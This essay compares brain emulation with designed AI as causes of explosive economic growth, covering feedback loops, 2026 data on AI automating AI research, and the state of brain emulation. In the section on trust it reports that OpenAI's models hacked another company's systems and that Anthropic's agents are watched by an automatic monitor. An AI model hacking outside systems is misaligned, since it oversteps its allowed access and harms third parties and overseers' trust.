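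Emulation suits Hanson's side of the debate with Yudkowsky better than other kinds of machine intelligence do. Every project would be copying the same kind of brain, so a method that worked for one would probably work for its rivals. AI designs can differ much more, and Yudkowsky expected that to widen the gaps between competitors. Emulations also start with human abilities, so the first project to succeed doesn't immediately gain a better designer. The exception is a race in which all the projects need only one more fact about neurons, the same for each, because success then depends on a single discovery.

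Hanson held much the same view in 2023. A critical post, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, quotes him as expecting a transition of roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. He thought AI was the most likely cause, perhaps as emulations or perhaps in more alien forms. He argued that for one venture to outgrow the rest of the world, it would have to keep rivals from using its key innovation throughout the explosion and manage enormous internal coordination problems.

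The critic answered that a superintelligence could build its own productive economy and would find coordination easy. Hanson replied that an AI has such abilities only after it has pulled ahead, so they cannot explain how it escaped its owners' notice while it was still growing. That is a good objection to the critic's answer, though it doesn't rule out a fast feedback loop that begins with modest abilities. The critic made a stronger point in asking why past jumps in growth should be a guide to how a new mechanism will behave.

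### What the growth model leaves out

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up, and uses Hanson's growth model as an example of a speed-up. An economy that doubles in months is startling, he writes, but the model includes no agent smarter than existing people. It therefore cannot be used to determine whether such an agent would invent still smarter ones.

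He wants to know the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a mind gets when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself again. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The average number of neutrons that each neutron produces is called k. If k is below 1, pulling a control rod out a little makes the number of neutrons rise and then level off, but if k is above 1, the number keeps growing.

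In Fermi's reactor, k reached 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of neutrons emerge after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on the delay in the loop as well as on k.

Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for machine intelligence:

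- With k below 1, there is a fizzle. If w units of work improve an AI by only log w, reinvesting the gain achieves almost nothing. When w is a million, log w is about 14, and adding 14 to a million hardly changes its logarithm.
- With k slightly above 1, there is what he calls combustion. AI gradually does more of the world's work, and growth rises across the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it.
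- With k well above 1 and only short delays, there is an explosion. An AI rewrites its software or gets access to more of the servers that already exist, without waiting for anyone to build chip factories.

Yudkowsky's case for the explosion relies partly on human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to reach *Homo erectus* from earlier ancestors, so better brains did not become exponentially harder to produce. People then invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge or speed up their own brains. An AI that could do both should therefore improve faster than humanity has. Yudkowsky admits that his summary of the evolutionary evidence is "incredibly oversimplified". Even if the summary is right, the argument makes faster improvement plausible but does not show that k would be above 1.

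Yudkowsky's criticism of Hanson's model is correct, but it concerns what the model covers rather than whether emulations would speed up growth. An emulation take-off would suffer less than an intelligence explosion from the fizzle Yudkowsky describes, in which millions of copies of von Neumann achieve little more than one because the easy discoveries have already been made. A million emulated accountants could still do the accounts of a great many firms. An emulation take-off depends on cheap labour being useful, which is a weaker requirement than sustained returns on research.

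### Loops through software and chips

In 2025, the research organisation Forethought divided the feedback in designed AI into three loops with different delays. The quickest is the software loop, in which AI systems find better algorithms, which produce more capable AI from the same chips, and the improved AI searches for better algorithms again. The main delay is the time needed to train each new model.

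Another loop goes through chip technology, where AI designs better chips to train and run better AI. A further loop goes through chip production, where AI and robots make more chips, which run more AI. This loop is the slowest because it requires new factories. Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first and chip production last.

If the software loop is too weak to cause an explosion alone, it might still cause one together with better chip technology. If the two together are too weak, adding more chip production might be enough. Each extra loop makes the total feedback stronger but slower, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's reactor.

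Hanson's emulation economy depends mainly on the hardware loops, because most of the acceleration in his growth model comes from cheaper computers. A designed AI could go through many rounds of software improvement before it affected the wider economy, but an emulation economy would have to build more computers almost from the beginning, unless there was a large hardware overhang.

The type of loop also affects who can lead. A single laboratory could run a software loop in secret on chips it already owned. To speed up chip production, it would need suppliers of machinery, materials and electricity, most of whom could also sell to its rivals. Yudkowsky's scenario is therefore more plausible for a software loop, and Hanson's for an economy that has to manufacture the hardware for its new workers.

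### Better brains and better teams

People could also start a loop by improving themselves. In an example from Yudkowsky's 2007 post, people with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their improved minds to design the next generation of interfaces. This loop has the same form as Good's, but it would be slow because each new implant needs tests and operations on living people. Genetic improvement would be slower still, since the improved designers would have to grow up first.

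Employers also could not copy enhanced people, and the ability to be copied is the most important economic feature of emulations. Producing ten thousand brilliant engineers would require successfully enhancing and educating ten thousand people. Enhancement could produce minds better than any person alive, but the workforce could not grow as fast as factories can build computers.

Networks of people are easier to expand, and Engelbart's team was an early attempt to improve one deliberately. The team is only one case, and computer tools did later transform office work. But those gains came over decades and from thousands of firms, so they look more like what Hanson describes than like one project suddenly overtaking the rest of the world.

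| Account | What jumps | What feeds back | What limits it | Can one project lead? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | Number and speed of human-level workers | Income buys computers that run more workers | Scans, neuron models, hardware, energy, law | Briefly, or for longer with a large overhang | Growth models and two past growth jumps; no human emulation |
| AI software | Ability and efficiency of AI on existing chips | AI finds better algorithms for AI | Harder ideas, experiments, data, training time | Most easily of the five | AI now speeds up research; no proof that the loop can sustain itself |
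| Chip technology | Computing power per chip | AI designs better chips to run AI | Testing and manufacturing | Only with chip makers' help | Chips improved for decades with human designers |
| Chip production | Number of chips | AI and robots build chip factories | Construction, materials, energy | Unlikely, because suppliers are many | Factories still need people |
| Enhanced or networked humans | Ability of people or teams | Better minds design better enhancements | Medical tests, education, slow generations | Unlikely | Engelbart's team did not take off |

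### AI research by AI in 2026

The software loop is the only one of these for which there is much direct evidence, and most of that evidence comes from AI companies describing themselves. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it.

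METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. It also objected that Anthropic had neglected the possibility of a large acceleration before AI automates research completely.

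Tests with a fixed goal are easier to interpret. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

The result depends heavily on how much room the original code leaves for improvement. METR gave six AI models a similar task based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a project whose contributors compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The models started from code that people had already optimised many times, spending roughly 16 hours of work on each 1 per cent gain in speed. According to The Decoder, the models made only small contributions.

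*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. The first laboratory to acquire the robot collects a lot of fruit very quickly, but this doesn't show that it can keep harvesting at the same rate.

Choosing what to try next may be harder to automate than carrying it out. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher's choice had sent a work session off course, and asked its models what they would have done. A separate Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the person's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model from the previous November. But in moments where the person had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

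In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of it, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that the company sampled about 15,000 tasks, had Claude study how people and AI did them, and had a separate Claude model assign the ratings. Anthropic is thus using the system under study as the judge, and a share of tasks does not directly measure the speed of progress, though the index may still track a real trend.

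OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegated. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that more research activity does not by itself establish faster scientific progress.

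OpenAI estimates that its best models improved by 16.4 points a year from August 2025 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score (reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI had found a rate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024, so OpenAI's rate was about 17 per cent higher.

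METR found a much larger acceleration at Anthropic, after an investigation with unusually deep access to the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's November report, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, and thinks the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. The difference from OpenAI's figure may reflect different baselines or a real difference between the companies. Either way, it is too early to treat a doubling as the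 pace of the whole field.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Progress can speed up without becoming an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI would keep accelerating even if human researchers, training computers and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

(return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

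The return to research is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return to 1. They estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become e times (about 2.7 times) more efficient. The product of these two numbers and the proportional increase in research effort from each additional point exceeds 1 if that increase is more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

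To estimate the actual figure, they note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, each point has added

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9 per cent

This is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over the same 16 points to reach 15 per cent per point. But the benefit per point seems to be increasing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

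By their numbers, a loop below the threshold can also have a large effect. At 9 per cent per point, the product is about 0.6, so one unit of algorithmic progress leads to a further 0.6 units, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of about 2.5. A company whose outside inputs kept growing could therefore see algorithmic progress more than double even if its loop could never run on its own. METR's doubling at Anthropic is consistent with either this or the early stage of an explosion.

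Several bottlenecks could stop the benefit from rising. AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as for thinking. Some improvements work well only in very large training runs, so finding them sooner brings little gain until somebody builds a larger computer. Other improvements can only go so far. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. In a separate note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine co-authors say that the evidence for these limits is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a rapid, extended acceleration.

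An acceleration inside laboratories might also remain narrow. Work in software and mathematics is easy to check, so AI could improve greatly at it while remaining much less useful for messier work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect from AI on their firms' productivity or employment over the previous three years. In the emulation argument, by contrast, emulations would affect ordinary employment at about the same time as research, because an emulated accountant could do an accountant's job from the start.

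### From copied brains to copied programs

Many arguments about emulations apply to AI agents too, because they require only that firms can copy their workers. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforces of leading laboratories will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Mint reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company can add more agents by using more computers, though 30,000 agents aren't equivalent to 30,000 human researchers.

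The economic test for an emulation is whether it costs less than its work is worth, and the same test applies to AI agents. Each day in October, OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 of agent work at list prices, and agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher. That comes to very roughly $420 for each eight-hour day of agent work. A skilled engineer would be cheap at that price, but many agents fail at their tasks and people still have to check the results.

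Hanson's plateau applies poorly to AI agents, because they lack the full range of a person's abilities. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25 per cent of those that required writing code to run finished models. Firms can therefore automate one kind of task at a time, and growth may rise in stages.

Like sped-up emulations, AI researchers have to wait for the slowest part of the work. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck when engineers began to produce code faster than their colleagues could review it. An emulated laboratory could copy its best reviewers as well as its programmers, but a laboratory with AI agents can do the same only if it trusts AI to review code.

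The comparison with emulations is also weakest on trust. Shulman imagined managers testing a loyal person's emulation and then relying on fresh copies of it. Anthropic, by contrast, uses an automatic monitor to check every action its agents take, and in August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. Emulations could also deceive their owners or go mad, and copying would multiply those faults too. But people would have known the original person for years and would have some idea of what she wanted, whereas an AI's developers have to infer its aims from its training and behaviour.

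## Will emulation come before advanced AI?

The scenario in Hanson's 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First* depends on intelligence being harder to design than to copy. The brain is one of the most complex systems known, and Hanson suggested that designing something equally capable might be one of the hardest tasks engineers ever attempt. If so, computers would match the brain's raw power well before anyone could program them to think like a person, which would give neuroscientists time to learn how to copy a brain.

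### If AI is hard

Hanson's condition is that losing a large fraction of human labour would still cut output by a large fraction. In his scenario this holds even though machines beat people at many specific tasks and good software makes people many times more productive. As long as it holds, most people keep working, most wealth consists of the ability to work, and a machine that can replace a whole person is extremely valuable.

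No economy in late 2026 could run without its human workers, so AI is still hard by that test. This shows only that designed AI has not yet arrived in Hanson's sense, and emulation has not arrived either. AI agents now complete many research tasks that would take a skilled person several hours, while nobody has faithfully emulated a worm with 300 neurons.

Hanson compared writing a mind from scratch with porting one from a brain, but he left out training, the method that has worked best. Engineers now train neural networks on huge amounts of data and get capable software without knowing in detail how it works. Hanson saw the main advantage of emulation as not having to understand the mind in detail, and training shares that advantage without needing a brain scan.

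Hardware has followed Hanson's scenario more closely. He assumed for illustration that a brain model would need 10^15 instructions per second, and a single leading AI chip can now exceed that number of simple operations per second. The spare computing power went into training AI before neuroscientists had a brain model to run. By 2023, Hanson thought AI was the most likely cause of the next jump in growth, whether or not that AI took the form of emulations.

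### The right behaviour for the right reasons

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes in detail how far emulation has come. It defines a simulation as a model that produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, and an emulation as one that produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

A language model trained on somebody's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make up an answer. An emulation of the writer would either remember the event or report having no memory of it. A diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain.

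A simulation that could do everything a lawyer does would have the same effect on wages as an emulated lawyer, because an employer would not care which one did the work. Copying the internal causes of behaviour is useful because the copy should then also behave correctly in situations nobody recorded. If engineers can get equally reliable behaviour by training software on other data, the result is designed AI, and they have no economic need to emulate a brain.

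The website *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), lists the requirements for a minimal brain emulation: nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of their synapses, several types of cell, and time steps short enough to follow individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses that most neurons use to signal. The list does not include learning. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons sets a higher standard that includes hormones and changes in wiring caused by activity, and says that no existing model has all the parts he considers necessary. A minimal emulation of a person might hold a conversation but form no lasting memories, so it could do only short jobs.

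### Five nervous systems

Researchers have made most progress with small animals. The table gives the position in 2025, based on the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete, in about ten datasets | About half the neurons | Crawl and respond to simple stimuli |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain, roughly once a second | Reproduce single circuits, such as holding position in a current |
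| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Most of the brain, but usually without separating single cells | Predict responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% | Up to a million neurons, or about 1% | Reproduce activity in patches of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth | Tiny regions, in patients | Run at full scale with mostly guessed wiring |

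Research on the worm C. elegans suggests that a wiring diagram alone is not enough for emulation. Biologists published the worm's connectome in 1986, pieced together from several animals, and forty years later nobody has a faithful emulation. The volunteer project OpenWorm, which began in 2011, built a detailed simulated body that can crawl, but its nervous system sent signals to the body without receiving any back. A newer model, BAAIWorm, adds this sensory feedback and moves in realistic zigzags.

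Progress has been slow partly because much of the worm's signalling doesn't follow the wiring. Researchers stimulated individual neurons with light and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the connectome predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. The worm has more than 300 such signalling peptides, about as many as it has neurons. Its neurons also mostly use graded voltages instead of spikes, so it may be a worse guide to the human brain than its simplicity suggests.

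The zebrafish larva is transparent, so researchers can watch nearly its whole brain through a microscope. One team recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish for about two hours and expects to map the same fish's wiring, which would produce one of the very few datasets with both the activity and the connections of one individual. But the team captured only about one image a second, roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons, and held the fish's head still throughout.

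### Too little data

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page summary of the project, names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but gives much less information about how strongly one affects another or how either changes with experience. Modellers can try to infer the missing values from recordings of neural activity, but many different sets of values can produce the same recording. To find out which set is right, researchers have to interfere with neurons and see what changes.

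Physics limits these experiments in large brains. Researchers can spend years imaging dead tissue under a microscope, but they have to measure a living brain quickly and from the outside in. Tissue scatters light, which limits recordings of single cells to about the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record all of a mouse's neurons at once, apart from speculative ideas such as tiny implanted sensors.

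One plan is to collect complete data on small animals and learn how a neuron's shape, connections and molecules determine its behaviour. Modellers could then use a scan of a mouse or human brain to predict how its neurons behave, without having recorded their activity. Emulating a person by destructive scanning depends on this step working. If two neurons can look identical in a scan and still behave differently in ways that matter, a finer scan will have to capture the difference.

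Learning makes the problem harder. Microscopes can show the details of a synapse in dead tissue, but to find the rules of learning, researchers need to know how synapses change over hours and days. They can't scan a brain in full detail and then scan it again days later. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no substantial dataset on such changes exists for the zebrafish.

### One free number

The strongest evidence that wiring is enough for some purposes comes from the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 127,000 of its brain's neurons and over 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, loses some of the total as time passes, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

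w(i→j) = W × (number of synapses from i to j) × (+1 if i excites, −1 if i inhibits)

The synapse counts came from the connectome, and the signs came from predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. Shiu's team had to fit only one number, W. They chose it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthpart fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

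The team then activated different taste neurons in the model, as well as the neurons in the antennae that trigger grooming, and noted which other neurons responded. They compared the results with recordings from real flies and with experiments in which researchers had silenced particular neurons or switched them on with light. They also used the model to discover that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

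People often credit the model with 95 per cent accuracy, slightly above the 91 per cent of 164 predictions, or about 149, that Zanichelli and colleagues report as correct. Their report is unlikely to understate Shiu's result, since he is one of its five authors. The figure measures success on a set of predictions, mostly about two circuits that biologists already understood fairly well, one of which was used to calibrate the model. It is easily misread as a measure of how much of a fly the model reproduces.

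The model also leaves out a good deal. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active. It has no direct electrical connections between cells, treats dopamine as simple excitation, and keeps its synapses fixed. Such a crude model, with one adjustable number, did impressively well, which supports the hope that many details below the level of the synapse can be ignored. But choosing whether to eat sugar is the kind of behaviour that should depend most on inherited wiring. The fly experiments don't test whether a scan could recover learned skills, such as a lawyer's.

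### A body that already knows how to walk

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in which Shiu holds equity, showed a video of a model of the fly's brain connected to a simulated body. It takes some care to work out which of the body's animal-like movements came from the brain model.

Lifelike movement is weak evidence of an emulated brain, because simulated flies could walk before anyone connected them to a connectome. In the first version of the body simulator NeuroMechFly, the simulated fly already walked with a real fly's usual gait, moving its legs in alternating groups of three. Another team trained an ordinary artificial neural network to make a simulated fly walk, fly and turn sharply by imitating recordings of real flies.

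Shiu's model also leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which has about 33,000 neurons and contains the circuits that move the legs. The brain model can signal the body to walk, turn or groom, but the body simulator's controllers must calculate how to move each joint. Eon's demonstration shows that engineers can connect a brain model to a simulated body and get sensible behaviour, but not that anyone has emulated a whole fly.

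Researchers released a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in 2025, so modellers can next try to replace the borrowed controllers with the fly's own circuits. If the simulated fly then walked without any training, and also learned to avoid a smell that preceded a shock, the case for emulation would be much stronger. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

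### The price of a map

Mapping has quickly become cheaper. The original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. Most of the saving came from software that traces neurons through the images, with people correcting its mistakes.

A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion to pay people to correct the tracing. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million would be enough, roughly a 70- to 210-fold reduction in cost. His estimate relies on three advances. A swelling gel can enlarge brain tissue twentyfold, so light microscopes can replace electron microscopes. Protein "barcodes" give neurons different colours, so software can tell them apart. PATHFINDER, a program from Google, corrects tracing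 errors that people used to correct by hand.

His estimate works out at about $1.40 per neuron. At that price, a human map would cost about $120 billion. Scaling by volume instead gives about $300 billion, because a human brain is some 3,000 times larger than a mouse's but has only about 1,200 times as many neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts a human emulation project at $10 billion or more, a decade or more from now. To bring the project near $10 billion, the cost of mapping would have to fall by at least another factor of ten.

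Even the mouse figure is a forecast. The barcode method's published demonstration covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is some 45,000 times larger. The method also requires living neurons, because viruses carry the barcode genes into the cells, which then make the coloured proteins. A human volunteer would therefore need gene therapy throughout the brain before the fatal scan. Builders could avoid this by using better tracing software instead, at the risk of more errors.

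Electron microscopes don't need barcodes, but they are slow. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the most advanced machines, and that a human brain would take well over 100,000. The images of the human brain would fill one to three billion terabytes before compression.

### Thousands of chips per mind

The computing needed for an emulation depends on how much detail each neuron requires. The simplest useful model treats a neuron as a single point, while a more realistic one divides it into five compartments with different voltages. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron requires 0.3 to 4 million calculations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. Emulating the whole mouse brain would therefore take about 10^14 calculations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single leading chip can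 calculate that fast, but it holds only 288 gigabytes, so storing the emulation's state takes four to seven chips.

On the project's website, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a human brain would take 10^19 calculations per second and one to three petabytes of memory. The computing figure is the same as Kurzweil's estimate for simulating every synapse, but it is uncertain, since the website's figure for a mouse is 50 to 100 times higher than the full report's. The memory figures agree much better. On memory alone, one human emulation would need about 3,500 to 10,400 chips with 288 gigabytes each.

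At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for each such chip, running one emulated person would cost between $10,000 and $31,000 an hour, even if the chips could do all the calculations at full speed. If chip prices halve every two years, that cost would take 15 to 19 years to fall to $50 an hour.

In the largest attempt so far, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips in 2024. According to Asimov Press, they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, although MRI cannot show single cells. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as in a real brain. Even with these shortcuts, the simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain. It was a useful test of the hardware, but it could not have reproduced the researcher's thoughts because its connections were invented.

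Communication between chips also limits how fast an emulation can run. A signal takes roughly a millisecond to pass from one neuron to the next, so the chips have to exchange results about a thousand times per second of brain time. At 1,000 times human speed, they would have to do this every microsecond, about the time a message takes to cross a fast computer network. The very fast researchers in Shulman's scenario would therefore need much more compact hardware than a hall full of today's chips.

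### Stanford's digital twin

Some projects that sound like brain emulation have a different aim. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected over five years from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours per person. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford declined to say how much they are giving.

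Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) plans ten sets of experiments, each covering a different area of mental life. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention to parts of them, answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced. The scanners use strong magnets to track blood flow and sensitive detectors to pick up the magnetic fields of active neurons, without harming the brain.

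A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, which these scanners can't tell apart. Zanichelli and colleagues largely leave such methods out of their survey because the methods lack the detail emulation requires. A model trained on scans of many people would be a simulation by their definition, and it would represent an average brain. It might predict which brain regions respond to a film, or help doctors plan treatment, but it would not contain anyone's memories or professional skills. The Transmitter notes that questions remain about whether such a model is feasible or scientifically useful, even for its own purposes.

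### What would have to go wrong with AI

Schons once found brain emulation absurd, but now thinks that people reading his essay will live to see a human brain running on a computer. He expects this "in the next few decades" rather than the next few years. The median date in Sandberg's main simulation is 2064, which is in the same range. For emulation to come first, designed AI would have to go decades without becoming able to replace most human workers.

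Emulation could come before advanced AI. AI companies might run short of data, money or electricity, or their systems might never learn a new job as reliably as people do. Hanson's original condition would then hold, in a world with enormous computing power but no general replacement for human workers. That world would also have a large hardware overhang, because the chips built for AI could run the first emulations.

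Governments might also ban designed AI for fear of losing control of it, while allowing research on emulation. The ban would have to last until emulation worked, which would take more than a few years, and every government that enforced it would have to resist using better AI in the meantime. People who wanted emulation for safety would also have to show that an emulated person was easier to trust than a designed AI, which is hard to establish before any emulation exists.

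The third possibility is that somebody spends far more on emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. Basic neuroscience has received about half a billion dollars a year over the past two decades, less than the price of one large AI data centre. Because funding is so low, a determined government could speed up progress a great deal by buying microscopes and hiring engineers. But more money would not remove every delay, because researchers have to learn from flies and fish which details matter before they know what to look for in a mouse, and learn from mice before they risk emulating a person.

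None of these possibilities can be ruled out, but each requires a large change from the situation in 2026. Designed AI is ahead, and it has far more money and products that pay for further research. Emulation has no comparable income until it works, unless partial brain models prove valuable for testing drugs or treating disease.

### Borrowing from brains

Emulation research could even help designed AI arrive first, because engineers could take design principles from scanned brains, as Kurzweil expected, without completing an emulation. Schons considers this one of the attractions of the research. He compares brain models to laboratory tools that would let people study nature's solutions to computational problems and use them elsewhere.

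Some research already draws on both brain emulation and AI. One group built a model of the fly's visual system with about 45,000 neurons. They took the connections from anatomical data and set the unknown parameters by training the network to detect motion in films. The trained network reproduced several known properties of the fly's real neurons. Other groups train networks to predict brain activity from past recordings, without using wiring data. Such methods can improve models of brains, and one that worked unusually well might also improve AI.

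But brain mapping has contributed little to AI's recent progress, which has come mostly from more computing power, more data and better training methods. A field of a few hundred people is unlikely to speed up AI much. The risk of speeding it up would be larger if emulation received tens of billions of dollars, because the money would also pay for many more discoveries about how brains learn. Anyone who funds emulation in the hope that it will overtake designed AI has to allow for this risk.

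### When AI does the neuroscience

AI already helps emulation research much more than emulation research helps AI. In 2018, reconstructing one fly neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of human work. By 2021, better software had cut the time for correcting a neuron to 19 minutes. An AI that could reconstruct neurons unaided would remove most of the human labour from mapping. AI systems could also design experiments, write the simulation software and search for shortcuts.

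Some of the physical work could not be hurried. Technicians or robots would still have to prepare and scan the tissue, and neurons grown in a dish for experiments take months to mature. Because the scan destroys the brain, a careful project would want to emulate a mouse successfully and check that the emulated mouse could still learn after some weeks before scanning a person.

The formula for sped-up researchers in Shulman's scenario applies here too. Suppose emulation would take 30 years with today's tools, and a fifth of that time is physical work that AI can't shorten. Emulation would still take six years, however capable the AI. With many more machines working in parallel, the physical share might shrink to a thirtieth, which leaves one year. Even finishing in one year would require nearly everything to work the first time.

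An AI able to finish the neuroscience that quickly could presumably do most other office work too, and firms could run it on as many chips as they could buy. Hanson's growth model applies to any cheap replacement for human workers, so AI would already have caused the jump in growth expected from emulation. By the time emulations arrived, they would be competing with AI.

Emulations would begin that competition at a large cost disadvantage. OpenAI's agents cost very roughly $50 for an hour of work in October 2026, although they often fail and need checking. At the assumed rental price, an emulated person would cost 200 to 600 times as much. Cheaper chips would close the gap between an emulation's cost and a human wage, but they wouldn't make emulations cheaper relative to AI, because both run on the same kind of hardware. To catch up, emulations would need savings that AI didn't share. Hanson's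 cost-cutting stage might provide them, since a thousandfold saving would bring the price down to between $10 and $31 an hour, but AI software would also be getting more efficient during those years.

Emulations could still matter economically if AI's abilities remained uneven. Suppose AI did 95 per cent of the work in an economy but was unreliable at some essential tasks, perhaps judging what a client wants or handling situations its training data didn't cover. The supply of human workers would then limit growth, as in "weak link" models. An emulation with a person's whole range of abilities could do those tasks, and could be worth thousands of dollars an hour. AI would have caused the first speed-up and helped to build the emulations, which would cause a second by removing the last shortage of human labour.
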